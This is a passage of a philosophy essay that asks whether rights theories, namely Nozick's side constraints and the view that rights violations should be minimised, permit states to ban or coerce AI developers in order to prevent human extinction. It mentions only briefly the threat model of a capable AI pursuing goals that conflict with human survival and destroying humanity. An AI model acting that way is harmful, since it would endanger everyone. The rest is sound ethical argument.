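# Rights, Side Constraints and the Regulation of AI to Prevent Extinction

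## The question and the ideas it rests on

Regulating artificial intelligence to prevent human extinction raises the old question in political philosophy of how far a government may limit some people's liberty to protect other people's lives. Some researchers hold that companies building advanced AI could unintentionally kill everyone. If they are right, and if people have a right not to be killed, the case for restricting those companies looks simple, because no other business could violate so many people's rights at once. Why should a state that takes rights seriously not restrict the liberty of a few developers in order to prevent everyone from being killed?

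The worry about extinction is that an AI system much more capable than people might pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, and destroy humanity on purpose or by accident in reaching it. According to the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, leading AI researchers agree that conflict between humans and AIs with different goals could lead to catastrophic violence. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* cites 2022 work by Cohen and colleagues on plausible conditions under which a sufficiently competent long-term planner would make extinction likely, but argues that systems that only learn to imitate people carry little such risk.

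Even if the worry is correct about at least one developer, a difficulty remains, because "taking rights seriously" can mean two things. A government may want as few violations of rights as possible, whoever commits them. Or it may refuse to commit any itself, which leaves open what it should do about violations by others. The difference matters for regulation because a legal ban is backed by force. The online essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with P. J. O'Rourke's reminder that someone who will not pay taxes faces a fine, then jail, then a bullet if he tries to escape. Someone who ignores an order to shut down a computer cluster faces much the same. So a government that regulates to protect rights has to consider whether the regulation itself violates any.

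### Rights, claims and the minimal state

A right, in the sense that matters most here, is a claim on somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines it through a matching duty: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The "something" can be an omission. A child has a claim against every other person that they not abuse him, and each of them owes him that. The right not to be killed has the same form. A privilege is a different thing: a person has a privilege to do something when she has no duty not to do it, as with picking up a shell on a beach. A developer who asserts a right to train a model is normally asserting both, a privilege to train it and a claim that others leave him alone. (Whether he has the privilege when the model may kill people is one of the matters in dispute.)

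Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, started from rights so strong that they put the existence of any state in question. He concluded that they permit a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing more. It may not force some citizens to help others or forbid people to do things for their own good. That makes it a demanding test for AI regulation. The minimal state could not adopt a licensing scheme meant to save users from their own bad judgment, but it may protect people against killing. If even this state may stop a dangerous developer, then anyone who grants governments wider powers should agree that those governments may stop him too, though they might be permitted to do so even if the minimal state is not.

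Still, a right not to be killed does not by itself include a right to protection from killers. If a stranger attacks you, he breaches a duty he owes you, but a bystander who does not intervene has not killed you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick and his anarchist opponents agree that a right to protection has to come from some special dealing between the parties, most often a contract. Others think the distinction matters little in practice. Holmes and Sunstein argued in 1999 that where citizens have rights to state enforcement, all rights are positive, meaning that someone has to provide something, such as police, courts or inspectors. People can therefore agree that a developer is about to violate everyone's rights and still disagree about what a government owes the victims.

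### Infringing and violating

Rights also conflict. Suppose John is starving and the only food he can reach is your pie. Even if he may eat it, he should apologise afterwards and pay you back if he can, which suggests that you still had a right to the pie. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) distinguishes infringing a claim from violating it. Someone infringes a claim when he fails to give another person what she had a claim to, and violates it only if he also ought not to have done so. If John may eat the pie, he infringes your right to it but does not violate it.

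Some philosophers don't use the category. They hold that a full statement of your right to the pie would include an exception for starving people, so John crosses no right at all. Thomson objects that this leaves the apology and the compensation unexplained.

When a state orders a developer to stop, it may have infringed none of his claims, infringed a claim with good reason, or violated one. If it infringed a claim with good reason, it may still owe him something for it. Nozick uses "violate" without separating the last two cases, so it matters which of them an argument depends on.

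Thomson also warns that having a right does not always make it permissible to enforce it. An owner has a claim that her neighbour not smash her flamingo, but if the only way to stop him is to shoot him in the foot, she has to let him smash it. Nobody will call a shutdown order too drastic when the alternative is everyone's death, but a means can be objectionable for reasons other than severity, such as being imposed on the wrong person.

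### Nozick's two structures

Nozick came to the distinction between goals and constraints through a puzzle about a state even smaller than the minimal state. This "ultraminimal state" keeps a monopoly on force, except for immediate self-defence, but protects only the people who buy protection from it. The puzzle is how its defender can hold that protecting rights is the only legitimate function of a state and still leave some people's rights unprotected. The question about AI has the same structure, with all of humanity in the place of the people who didn't buy protection.

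Nozick's reply is that the puzzle takes for granted that a moral concern can only work as a goal. Someone who builds respect for rights into the goal arrives at what he calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Ordinary utilitarianism tells people to bring about the greatest total happiness. Here the total of rights violations takes the place of happiness, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Nozick speaks only of a "total (weighted) amount" and gives no formula, but one is easy to write down. For any act *a* open to the agent, let *n*₁(*a*), *n*₂(*a*) and so on be the number of violations of each kind that will occur in the society if the agent does *a*, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the gravity of each kind. Then

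V(*a*) = *w*₁*n*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*n*₂(*a*) + …

and the agent should choose the act with the lowest V. The agent's own violations enter the sum at the same weight as anyone else's, and the formula rules out no act in advance.

The alternative treats rights as side constraints. The agent rules out every available act that violates a constraint C, then pursues her goal G with the acts that remain. A side constraint therefore limits what she may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer such constraints violated. She may not violate one even to prevent violations by other people.

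The two structures give different verdicts in a case of Nozick's. A mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning homes in part of a town. An official who could punish a man for the crime knows that the man is innocent, and that punishing him would help calm the mob. Suppose we assign invented weights of 100 to a killing, 50 to punishing an innocent person and 10 to burning down a home. If the mob will otherwise kill four people and burn twenty homes, the total without the punishment is 600. If punishing the man stops all of this, the total is 50, so minimizing the weighted sum requires punishing him. A side constraint against punishing the innocent forbids it without any comparison of totals.

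Philosophers had long used cases like this to object that ordinary utilitarianism ignores rights. Nozick points out that a theory can take rights into account and still justify punishing the innocent man. The punishment would be a *minimising violation*, a violation of one person's right committed to prevent more violations or more serious ones.

The two views differ in more than the size of the weights. In a footnote, Nozick considers someone who gives infinite weight to his own violations, so that no number of violations by others could outweigh one of his. He dismisses this as a "gimmicky" way of turning a constraint into a goal, since the goal now has the word "my" in it. But the "my" makes a difference. If the official gave more weight to avoiding punishment of the innocent, whoever carries it out, he would have more reason not to punish an innocent person, but equally more reason to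 punish one to prevent two such punishments. He avoids the second result only if the extra weight applies specifically to his own violations.

Philosophers call a reason *agent-relative* when it concerns the agent's own conduct ("do not kill") and *agent-neutral* when it is the same for everyone ("let there be fewer killings"). The standard example of an agent-relative reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* also uses, is that of a parent who may save his own child even if that means not saving two others. The exact boundary is contested, and the same encyclopedia's *Reasons for action* (2011) finds faults in each of the three main ways writers have drawn it. The rough distinction is enough here. A state's duty not to jail innocent people is agent-relative. The aim that fewer innocent people sit in jail, whoever put them there, is agent-neutral, and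 it could in principle give the state a reason to jail an innocent person.

The defender of the ultraminimal state can be consistent if he treats rights as side constraints, because he then refuses to violate rights but does not promise to minimise their violation. Nozick adds that a consistent position may still be unacceptable. He also concedes that there may be moral structures other than side constraints and minimising a weighted sum of rights violations, so an argument against the weighted sum does not by itself establish side constraints. He says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe, but that question is harder to avoid when the subject is extinction.

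### The paradox of deontology

After setting out side constraints, Nozick raised a challenge to them. If it matters so much that nobody violate a constraint C, he asked, "shouldn't that be the goal?" How can someone who cares about violations of C refuse to commit one when it would prevent others that are more extensive? This challenge has since become known as the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

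Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, illustrates the paradox with a simple case. If an agent violates one person, she sets off a chain of events that prevents two other agents from violating two other people in the same way. Intuitively, she is not permitted to do this. But it is hard to explain why, since the two people she would leave unprotected have the same right that she respects in the one.

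The Stanford entry on deontological ethics argues that the puzzle is especially severe for theories that start from the victim, even though they may seem able to solve it simply by saying that the one person has a right. If John's right gives everybody equal reason to protect it, and Mary and Susan have the same right, then it is unclear why nobody may violate John's right when that is necessary to protect theirs. A duty that mentions the agent ("*you* may not use John") avoids the contradiction but still faces a moral objection, because if such wrongs are bad, more of them would seem to be worse than fewer.

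According to the Stanford entry on Nozick, the puzzle is compelling because of two assumptions. The first is that an act is wrong because its results are bad, and the second is that several wrongs add up to something worse than one. If both are true, refusing to kill one person to prevent three killings looks like a mistake in arithmetic. Nozick accepts neither, because he thinks that people lead separate lives and that nobody's life is there to balance another's.

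### Three test cases

Proposals for AI regulation tend to mix several moral questions, which three simplified cases help to separate. In each case, a developer is about to run a system that will kill everyone, and the state succeeds in preventing it. The number of lives saved is therefore the same in all three, and only the treatment of particular people varies.

In *the single order*, the state orders the one dangerous firm to stop, using force if the firm refuses. This burdens nobody else. The case therefore raises only the question of whether stopping a person who is about to violate others' rights violates that person's own rights. If it does not, the state has broken no constraint and the paradox does not arise.

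In *the general ban*, ten firms are building similar systems and one of them is dangerous. The state stops all ten, perhaps because its officials cannot tell which one it is. The other nine threaten no one, so the case isolates the question of what the state may do to firms that pose no threat. Philosophers test killings that save a larger number by asking whether the plan would still work if the person who suffers from it did not exist. The ban passes this test, because if the nine firms had never opened, an order to the tenth would have saved everyone just as well. The state therefore restricts the nine without benefiting from their existence.

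In *the scapegoat*, the state jails an engineer it knows is innocent in order to frighten the others into stopping. This time the plan depends on having a victim, because nobody would stop without seeing him punished. The case adapts Nozick's mob case to the AI industry and isolates the question of whether preventing worse violations can ever justify a minimising violation. The engineer would have died with everyone else if the state had left him alone, whereas nothing in Nozick's case suggests that the mob is coming for the innocent man.

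## The view that the state should minimise rights violations

A state that aimed only to minimise rights violations would jail the innocent engineer if that were the way to save everyone. Most people find this hard to accept, but the view looks better when the violation is small. *Rights and Agency* (Sen, 1982) describes such a case. Donna learns that a gang plans to beat up her friend Ali, and the police don't believe her. To find out where Ali will be and warn him, she would have to break into the room of Charles, who is away, and read a message Ali left there. Charles would hate this. If his right to privacy is a side constraint, Donna may not break in, even though the gang will then beat Ali.

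Sen thought that this was the wrong answer. Ordinary utilitarianism does not reliably give a better one, because a large enough gang's total enjoyment of the beating might outweigh Ali's suffering. Sen therefore proposed a "goal rights system", which counts the fulfilment of rights among the goals of action. In this system, a violated right makes an outcome worse, and people take this into account when they decide what to do. Charles's right still counts against the burglary, but Ali's right not to be beaten counts more heavily in its favour.

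Sen's system is looser than Nozick's utilitarianism of rights, whose only goal is to minimise rights violations. Sen's can include other goals, such as people's welfare. He also accepted that the person who would commit a violation might properly judge it to be worse than an onlooker would, and Nozick's version doesn't allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Nozick's version as a form of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts only by the states of affairs they bring about. Counting respect for rights as a good doesn't change this, since an act is still right only if it brings about the most good.

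This view appeals to a government because it starts from the people who could be killed, and it makes no difference to them whether their killer works for a company or for the state. The view also gives the government a duty to act. Side constraints limit what a state may do to developers, but by themselves they give it no reason to stop a developer from killing people. If a rights violation makes the world worse no matter who commits it, the state has a reason to prevent every killing it can.

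### The party leader in Ruritania

Libertarians should be the hardest people to persuade that the state ought to minimise rights violations, because they think rights leave it very little to do. Wójtowicz (2025) tries to persuade them in *Libertarianism, Individual Rights, and the Paradox of Deontology*. He addresses a dispute between minarchists, who accept a minimal state, and anarcho-capitalists, who reject any state and would leave protection to private firms. Anarcho-capitalists object that even a minimal state violates rights by taxing people and by forbidding them to hire rival protectors. Wójtowicz agrees, but defends the minimal state on the ground that there would be more violations without it.

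He imagines a libertarian party that has taken power in a country called Ruritania and reduced the government to a minimal state. Its leader is now considering whether to abolish the state altogether. Other places have tried this 100 times. In 42 cases, a neighbouring state invaded and set up a predatory government. In 27, the private defence agencies fought a bloody struggle that ended in a new state, and in 19 they formed a cartel that became one. Anarchy lasted for some time in the other 12, but with many times more murder and theft than in the minimal states nearby. He asks whether the leader should sign the decree abolishing the state.

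If he signs, he gets world A, in which he and his party violate nobody's rights but other people violate a great many. If he refuses, he gets world M, in which his party goes on violating rights through taxes and its monopoly on force, but the total is much smaller. Wójtowicz's argument for refusing has five steps:

(a) X values people's rights not being violated.

(b) There would be more violations in world A than in world M.

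(c) So X has a reason to prefer M to A.

(d) If X can choose between them, he should choose M.

(e) So anyone who values rights in this way should support a minimal state, provided there is good reason to believe that anarchy would increase violations.

As it stands, the argument would justify too much. Wójtowicz borrows a case from the philosopher Andreas Bruns in which you could murder your rich uncle and use the inheritance to save people from starvation. If you don't, James will murder his two slightly less rich uncles and save the same people. Steps (a) to (d) apply to this choice as they do to the party leader's, since one murder is fewer than two. Yet Wójtowicz accepts that most people have a strong intuition that you may not kill your uncle. He therefore needs a reason to treat states differently from individuals.

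Wójtowicz suggests a division of labour. Private persons would follow the Non-Aggression Principle, which forbids anyone to start using force against other people or their justly acquired property. Trusted public institutions that citizens can control would follow a Minimisation of Aggression Principle, which lets them use such force when this prevents further violations. For AI, this would allow the state to stop laboratories but would not allow a citizen to do so because he is convinced that a laboratory is dangerous. Wójtowicz also says that the state would have to dissolve itself if there were good reason to think that people's rights would fare better without it, so a licensing authority for AI would presumably have to close under the same condition.

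He gives five reasons why people's intuitions about murdering uncles may not carry over to the state:

- The state commits a lesser violation to prevent a graver one, since it taxes people to prevent murders and does not murder anyone itself.
- Everybody can expect to gain, whereas in the usual examples one particular person loses so that others may benefit.
- A public body acts under law and democratic control, which reduces the fear that preventive violations will get out of hand.
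- People can plan around coercion that they can predict. Wójtowicz thinks this reason is much weaker than the others.
- The difference in the number of violations may be enormous.

To support the second reason, Wójtowicz imagines that you are one of two quality controllers in a drug factory. The other controller hates humanity and deliberately lets through three poisoned tablets in every million. He offers to stop if you let through one in every million. You don't know who would take your tablet, and it might be someone he would have poisoned. The deal would cut every patient's risk by two thirds, so Wójtowicz thinks all rational people would consent to it.

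The deal seems to be permissible mainly because of the patients' consent, which gives less support to counting violations than he suggests. Each patient can accept the deal for her own sake, without caring about the total. Someone who thinks you may accept it need only believe that an agent may expose people to a danger if this makes each of them safer. That principle would not allow a surgeon to kill one patient for his organs to stop a colleague from killing two others, because the first patient would not benefit. But it might well allow a state to restrict developers who would otherwise die with everyone else.

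### A contradiction withdrawn

Wójtowicz was answering a 2022 paper in which Łukasz Dominiak and Igor Wysocki claimed that minarchists contradict themselves. They argue that if A has a right that B not assault him, then B may not assault him. If B may assault him to avoid a greater evil, A has no such right. Minarchists say that people have property rights and that the state may violate these rights to prevent worse violations, so on this argument they are calling the same act both permissible and impermissible.

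The charge would be just as damaging to anyone who wants to close a harmless laboratory to save lives while insisting that its owners have a right to run it. But Dominiak and Wysocki (2025) withdraw it in *Anarcho-Capitalism, Minarchism, and the Paradox of Deontology*. They now agree with the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer that a stronger duty can override a right without abolishing it, as long as the right-holder has some remedy, such as compensation. Their example is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 American case in which a crew kept their ship tied to another man's dock during a storm and the ship damaged the dock. The court accepted that this was prudent seamanship but still awarded the dock's owner compensation, so his right had been overridden but not abolished.

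Wójtowicz is right about this, and his opponents agree, but the point is fairly modest. A state can override someone's right without contradiction, just as John can eat your pie and owe you for it. It doesn't follow that preventing other people's violations is a good enough reason to override a right.

### The missing reason

Dominiak and Wysocki (2025) mainly object that Wójtowicz never supplies such a reason. He calls it rational to minimise violations, and they ask what "rational" means. If it means doing what satisfies your desires, a person who wants there to be few violations should choose the minimal state, but a person who wants not to violate rights himself should choose anarchy, and both would be equally rational. Or it could mean that something about having fewer violations gives everyone a reason to want that outcome, even when achieving it requires committing a violation. That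 would settle the matter, but anarcho-capitalists deny that such a reason exists, because their morality is agent-relative.

This is a fair criticism of the step from (a) to (c). "X values people's rights not being violated" can mean that X wants few violations to occur or that X wants to have no part in any. The conclusion follows only from the first meaning, and the party leader could care about rights in either way.

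The same criticism applies to Dominiak and Wysocki. They imagine someone who can either steal one wallet now and never steal again, or refrain now and steal five later. One might object that even a person who cares only about his own conduct should steal the one. They reply that he may simply want to obey the constraint now, and that this desire is not irrational. That may be true, but they have just argued that people's desires can't settle which morality is correct, so they too need to give a reason for the constraint. Wójtowicz quotes David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, who ask why respect for persons should forbid you to harm others "rather than requiring you to minimise harm". Dominiak and Wysocki do not answer this question. They say that the burden of proof is still on Wójtowicz, but he could equally say that it is on them.

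Dominiak and Wysocki also claim that Wójtowicz's position defeats itself. They say it is better for the hateful controller to let no poisoned tablets through because he has a duty not to poison people, so Wójtowicz's minimising depends on the side constraints he set out to question. But it depends only on there being something wrong with poisoning people. Wójtowicz can believe that killing violates a right and still deny that the duty not to kill is a side constraint. Dominiak and Wysocki add that there would be no violations if everybody respected the constraints. This is true, but they grant that the paradox of deontology arises only when somebody won't. Similarly, regulation to stop AI developers is needed only if some of them can't be trusted to restrain themselves.

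Their last argument is that their morality is better because it permits no violations, while Wójtowicz's permits some. In the factory, theirs forbids you to let the one tablet through and the other controller to let his three through. They accept that more people will then be poisoned. This seems an odd point in favour of a moral view, because condemning the man who poisons the patients doesn't make them any safer. Condemning every violation also doesn't settle the original question of whether you may commit one to prevent others.

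On the whole, Wójtowicz is more convincing than Dominiak and Wysocki about contradiction, but less convincing about step (c), where he assumes what they deny. Neither side shows that the other's way of caring about rights is mistaken.

### Why a state might differ from a person

The division of labour between individuals and governments could still give the minimising view some support. Even if side constraints limit what individuals may do to one another, something about governments might exempt them from those constraints.

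Sunstein and Vermeule argued along these lines in 2005, in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* Some economists had estimated that the death penalty deters murder, with one estimate of about 18 murders prevented per execution. Other economists disputed these estimates, and the argument depends on something like them being true. If they are, the state faces what Sunstein and Vermeule call a life-life tradeoff between executing some murderers and leaving more innocent people to be murdered. The usual objection is that executing someone is an act, while failing to deter a murder is only an omission. They reply that this distinction makes little sense for governments. Unlike a private person, a government always has some policy on murder, so when it decides against a measure it is still choosing how to protect its citizens.

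A legislature that has heard the evidence about a dangerous AI laboratory and doesn't intervene has chosen a policy that permits the laboratory to operate, and it can't claim that the matter is outside its responsibility.

Steiker replied in the same year, in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*. She accepts for the sake of argument that governments are a special kind of moral agent, but denies that this makes executions and undeterred murders equivalent, because the state kills on purpose when it executes someone but not when it fails to deter a murder. She also points out that if a state had to do whatever saved the most lives, it might have to adopt punishments far more brutal than the death penalty, so long as they deterred enough murders.

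Her reply seems right about what Sunstein and Vermeule establish, which is that a government must justify inaction as well as action. A police force that ignores a credible warning of murder has wronged the victim, perhaps gravely. But the officers haven't murdered him, and they would be doing something different if they shot an innocent man to frighten the murderer off. So a state that must choose between failing to protect people and violating someone's rights may be choosing between two wrongs, and the argument about omissions doesn't show which is worse.

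Enoch (2007), in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, challenges the distinction that Steiker relies on. Many philosophers hold that it is worse to intend a harm, as an end or as a means, than to cause it as a foreseen side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional doctrine of double effect forbids people to intend evils such as killing the innocent, even to reduce the number of similar acts, but may allow them to cause a death that they merely foresee. Enoch argues that, whatever this distinction is worth for individuals, it has no moral importance of its own when the agent is a state. If a minister cancelled a vaccination programme to save money, knowing that some children would die, it would be a poor defence to say that he did not intend the deaths. He is responsible for the effects of his policy, and people may reasonably expect him to answer for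 all of them.

If Sunstein and Vermeule are right about omissions and Enoch is right about intentions, a state loses two of the main reasons for treating a violation it commits differently from one it fails to prevent. The case for a minimising state has not gone much further than this. There is still a difference between closing nine harmless firms and jailing a harmless engineer, because only the second plan depends on having a victim. This is clear from how each plan works, whatever the minister intended.

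Nozick would have rejected the division of labour. He begins his book by claiming that there are things "no person or group may do" to individuals (quoted in Econlib's *Rights, Restrictions, and Reality*). He thought that a group cannot be justified in doing what its members would not be justified in doing (Essential Scholars 2022), since they cannot give it a permission that none of them has. If one person may not jail an innocent man to prevent two kidnappings, neither may ten people, or ten million who have elected a parliament.

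This is a strong principle, and it required Nozick to show how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, counts the attempt as a failure, and neither Wójtowicz nor his two opponents believe that real states came about innocently. Someone who accepts Nozick's principle but not his account of the state's origin may therefore have to conclude that no state is legitimate, and many people would sooner give up the principle.

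Anyone who gives up this view has to explain where the state's extra permission comes from. Part of the answer may be that governments can change what rights people have. Thomson notes that she has a right that her neighbours not leave their rubbish in front of her house except on Wednesdays, and that she has it only because of the town's regulations. But she would have a right that nobody break her nose whatever the regulations were. If a right to run a very large computer cluster would be more like the right about rubbish, a law against running one might not violate any right. The engineer's right not to go to jail for nothing is surely more like the right about noses, and a parliament could not remove it by statute.

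Wójtowicz's own reasons suggest another answer. He mentions that public institutions are open to control and that private people might abuse a power to violate some rights in order to prevent other violations. These are reasons to trust the state with that power more than private people, but they explain how the state comes to have it only if anyone who could be trusted would have it too. On that reading, everyone should aim to minimise violations, and the Non-Aggression Principle is a rule of thumb for people who would otherwise make mistakes. This view is coherent and needs no special morality for states. But it abandons the idea that constraints really govern private people, since it would allow a nephew to murder his uncle if he were certain that doing so would minimise rights violations.

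### The count in the three cases

Suppose the state can stop a firm that would kill everyone by issuing a single order. The order would reduce the number of rights violations from several billion to none, or to a handful if it violates the owners' rights. On this view, the state should issue the order in either case, provided that the firm really is dangerous and the order would work.

The general ban violates more rights, because nine of the ten firms threaten nobody. Still, the view favours it whenever the state cannot stop the tenth in a way that violates rights less, and most of Wójtowicz's reasons apply to it. Closing a firm is a much smaller violation than killing someone. The owners and staff of the nine firms would have died too, so they also gain from the ban. A legislature can enact it openly, and the firms can plan for it. For someone who thinks that a few businesses may have to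 suffer so that nobody is killed, this view gives a simple explanation of why.

By the same reasoning, this view permits jailing the engineer as a scapegoat. The invented weights in the mob case were 100 for a killing and 50 for punishing an innocent person. With about eight billion people alive, extinction would add 800 billion to the weighted total of rights violations, and jailing the engineer would add 50.

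On this view, the state may even have to choose the scapegoat over the ban. Suppose that each of the nine harmless firms employs 100 people, and that stopping someone from doing work he has a right to do has a weight of 1. The ban then adds 900 to the total, and jailing the innocent engineer adds 50. If either would save everyone, a state that minimises violations must leave the nine firms open and jail the engineer. This doesn't follow if the state can give the single order and the order violates no rights, because that plan then adds the least to the total and harms no innocent person. But officials who can't tell which firm is dangerous don't have that option.

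In practice no plan is certain to work, which makes the treatment of individuals matter even less. A plan with a one percentage point better chance of preventing extinction reduces the expected number of rights violations by eight billion. The difference between 900 and 50 violations is trivial by comparison. So the state should choose whichever plan is most likely to succeed, almost regardless of what it does to a few people.

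### Weights, rules and publicity

Giving wrongful punishment a higher weight would avoid this result only if the weight were more than 800 billion, which would make jailing one innocent person worse than murdering everyone alive. A state that could either rescue one innocent prisoner abroad or stop a murderer from killing all of humanity would then have to rescue the prisoner. The higher weight also would not rule out jailing one innocent person to prevent two such jailings elsewhere.

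Ordinary utilitarians commonly reply to such cases by looking for further consequences. Lecture notes from Pomona College discuss a version of the mob case in which one execution would save ten people, and point out that the execution may have other effects bad enough to outweigh ten lives. People might stop trusting the courts, for example. This reply is sensible when ten lives are at stake, but it is much harder to think of a side effect that would outweigh the lives of everyone.

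A more promising idea is to judge rules by how many rights violations they lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of consequentialism that assesses rules by their results and acts by the rules. Supporters of this view hope that it will not permit killing innocent people for some greater good. A state might likewise adopt the rule "never punish anyone you know to be innocent", because officials who are allowed to make exceptions will make too many. They may be mistaken about the danger or lie about it, and either seems likely enough when the danger is a technology that few of them understand.

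This argument is probably sound for everyday crimes, but for extinction the numbers are again a problem. Suppose a second rule allowed an exception when everyone's life is at stake. At the weights above, officials could wrongly invoke the exception 16 billion times for every time they used it to prevent extinction, and the total would only equal that under the strict rule. That is more wrongful uses than there are people alive to jail. The strict rule could still have the lower count if the exception itself made extinction more likely, perhaps because frightened engineers moved their work to places where no inspector could find it. That is possible, but then the engineer's safety depends on a forecast about how his colleagues will behave, rather than on anything the state owes him.

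Publicity looks like a better safeguard, and Wójtowicz emphasises it somewhat. The scapegoat plan may need secrecy. If the other engineers know that the jailed man did nothing wrong, they learn that obeying the law won't protect them, and they have less reason to obey it. A state that could act only on policies it was willing to announce could not use any plan that relied on convincing them of his guilt.

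Suppose parliament instead passes a law under which the state draws one engineer's name by lot every week and jails him until all dangerous work stops. Nobody has to pretend that he is guilty. The engineers know what will happen and can end it together by stopping. Jailing someone is a lesser violation than killing everybody, and the plan would prevent far more violations than it commits. A public institution carries it out under law. Every engineer can also expect to gain, since he would otherwise die. The lottery therefore meets all five conditions that Wójtowicz uses to distinguish the state from the nephew, although he proposed them to defend taxes and a police force and says that his principle is only a sketch.

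A defender of the minimising view may accept the lottery. He can say that the engineer has little to complain about if everyone would otherwise die, and that people who reject the lottery probably doubt that it would work. This is his most consistent reply, but it means that the engineer's innocence matters only because jailing him adds a violation to the total. If the defender would rather forbid the lottery whatever the total, he has adopted a side constraint, and he must then explain why respect for the engineer rules out jailing him when that would prevent so many worse violations.

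## The view that rights constrain the state even when more violations follow

Samuel Scheffler has pressed for such an explanation harder than anyone since Nozick. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) recalls that as an undergraduate he favoured moral views built on duties and found utilitarianism "thoroughly abhorrent". His worries about the duty-based views grew as he tried to work out how anyone could defend them.

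Scheffler calls side constraints "agent-centred restrictions". He could find a rationale only for something weaker, a permission for each person to give their own projects and commitments more weight than an impartial observer would. Such a permission would let a minister decline to jail the innocent engineer, but it would not forbid a more willing colleague to do so. It also has little relevance to a state, which has no personal projects or commitments.

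### Scheffler's argument

Scheffler, in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, restated the challenge in 1985 in reply to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

(1) From a moral point of view, it is preferable that nobody violates a constraint than that somebody does.

(2) From the same point of view, more violations are worse than fewer.

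(3) The badness of violations is the whole reason why nobody should commit one.

(4) If a goal is desirable and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, choosing that option is rational, other things being equal.

(5) Sometimes an agent can reduce the number of violations only by committing one, and nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice.

(6) So it is then rational to commit the violation, and a morality that forbids it looks irrational.

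Scheffler calls the principle in (4) "maximising rationality". People rely on it whenever they take the faster road to work, so the argument can trouble people who aren't utilitarians. Egoists rely on it too, but their view raises no such puzzle, because an egoist aims only at his own advantage and doesn't claim that everyone's advantage matters to him.

Scheffler presents this as a challenge, not a refutation. He allows that there may be more to rationality than maximising, so a defender of constraints could reject (4) for some choices. But she would need to explain why, and she couldn't just say that constraints seem natural, because the reasoning against them seems natural too. The best-known defences dispute (1), (2) or (3) instead.

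### Whether wrongs add up

Nozick denies (2). A person may sensibly put up with the dentist's drill to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. Nozick argues that a society is not a larger being that could likewise accept a wrong to one of its members for its own greater good, so using one person to benefit others does nothing for the person used.

The complaint that the engineer loses and only others gain is weaker when the alternative is extinction. He would have died with everyone else, so jailing him benefits him too. Nozick would still object, because he requires the person's consent even when the benefit is their own, as when someone is forced to go to the dentist. The engineer's only remaining complaint is that the state had no right to trade his freedom for his survival on his behalf.

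Separateness also seems to help the other side. Each person the firm would kill has only one life too, and it is no consolation to her that the engineer stayed out of prison. If separateness means that wrongs to different people never add up, it has an implication that few defenders of constraints would accept. Bruns's 2021 thesis *The Paradox of Deontology*, the source of the rich uncle case, cites John Taurek's 1977 argument that harms to separate people do not combine into a greater harm. On that view, a firm about to kill everyone threatens nothing worse than a man about to kill one stranger. Anyone who accepted this could not say that extinction is especially bad because it kills so many.

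Foot's doubt about (2) is narrower. She accepts that a benevolent person compares outcomes, and that if he can rescue either a small group or a large one, benevolence gives him reason to rescue the large one. But justice is also a virtue, and it forbids some actions, so benevolence can guide his choice only among those that remain. Foot thinks that when an act is unjust, it makes no clear sense in ordinary moral talk to ask whether the world would be "better" with that act and its results. So a minister who refuses to jail the engineer has not preferred a worse state of affairs to a better one. Only someone who already assumes consequentialism would describe his choice that way.

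Scheffler gives three reasons to doubt this. First, non-consequentialists often say that violating someone's rights would produce better results overall than respecting them, and they seem to know what they mean. Second, one can state the puzzle by counting violations, without mentioning states of affairs. Third, Foot herself admits that utilitarianism "tends to haunt" people who reject it, which would be mysterious if its central question were meaningless or biased.

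The point about counting is the weakest of these. Lippert-Rasmussen (1999), in *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?*, observes that a lower number of violations is a state of affairs whether or not anyone calls it one, just as "the marathon ended two hours ago" reports an event without using the word "event". Still, Scheffler's appeal to ordinary speech seems sufficient. A minister who lets everyone die because he won't jail an innocent man may be acting rightly, but few will believe him if he says he can't understand what people mean when they call this the worse outcome.

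### Constraints without a goal

Lippert-Rasmussen has a more promising reply. He argues that someone can accept a constraint without accepting (1), because constraints do not commit anyone to a view about which states of affairs are valuable. The rule "do not jail the innocent" does not give a minister a goal to pursue, so maximising rationality does not apply to it.

Even if the rule did set a goal, it might be the wrong one for Scheffler's purposes. If the goal is that no violations occur at all, an agent who must either commit one violation or allow five will miss it whatever she does. Bruns compares this to the children's game Operation, in which a player tries to lift a plastic piece out of a patient without touching the metal edge. A player who touches the edge has failed, no matter how many times he touches it. Minimizing violations is a different goal, which a defender of constraints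 need not have.

Scheffler had tried to block this reply in advance. Defenders of constraints want to say that a person should not violate rights even when he would profit from it. Scheffler asks what reason the person has to hold back if it makes no difference from the moral point of view whether he violates them. So he thinks defenders need (1) after all.

But the victim's claim could provide the reason. The engineer has a claim not to be jailed by the minister, which gives the minister a reason not to jail him, however much the minister would gain. That reason doesn't depend on ranking possible worlds by the number of innocent people in prison. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore seems right that constraints do not contradict themselves.

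That is of limited help to a state, because a state has the goal of reducing rights violations anyway. Lippert-Rasmussen grants that people who believe in constraints may have other ends that commit them to this goal. Protecting people from violations is practically the minimal state's whole purpose and is what justifies having one, so it has failed if it respects the engineer's right and everyone dies.

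Bruns restates the puzzle so that it no longer depends on goals. A person has reasons not to violate rights and also reasons to prevent violations, and she ought to do what she has most reason to do. When she can prevent many violations by committing one, it seems that the reasons for prevention must outweigh the reason against committing it. A defender of constraints who wants to avoid this conclusion has to deny (3) and explain what makes the reason against committing a violation stronger, which can't simply be that violations are bad.

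### Inviolability

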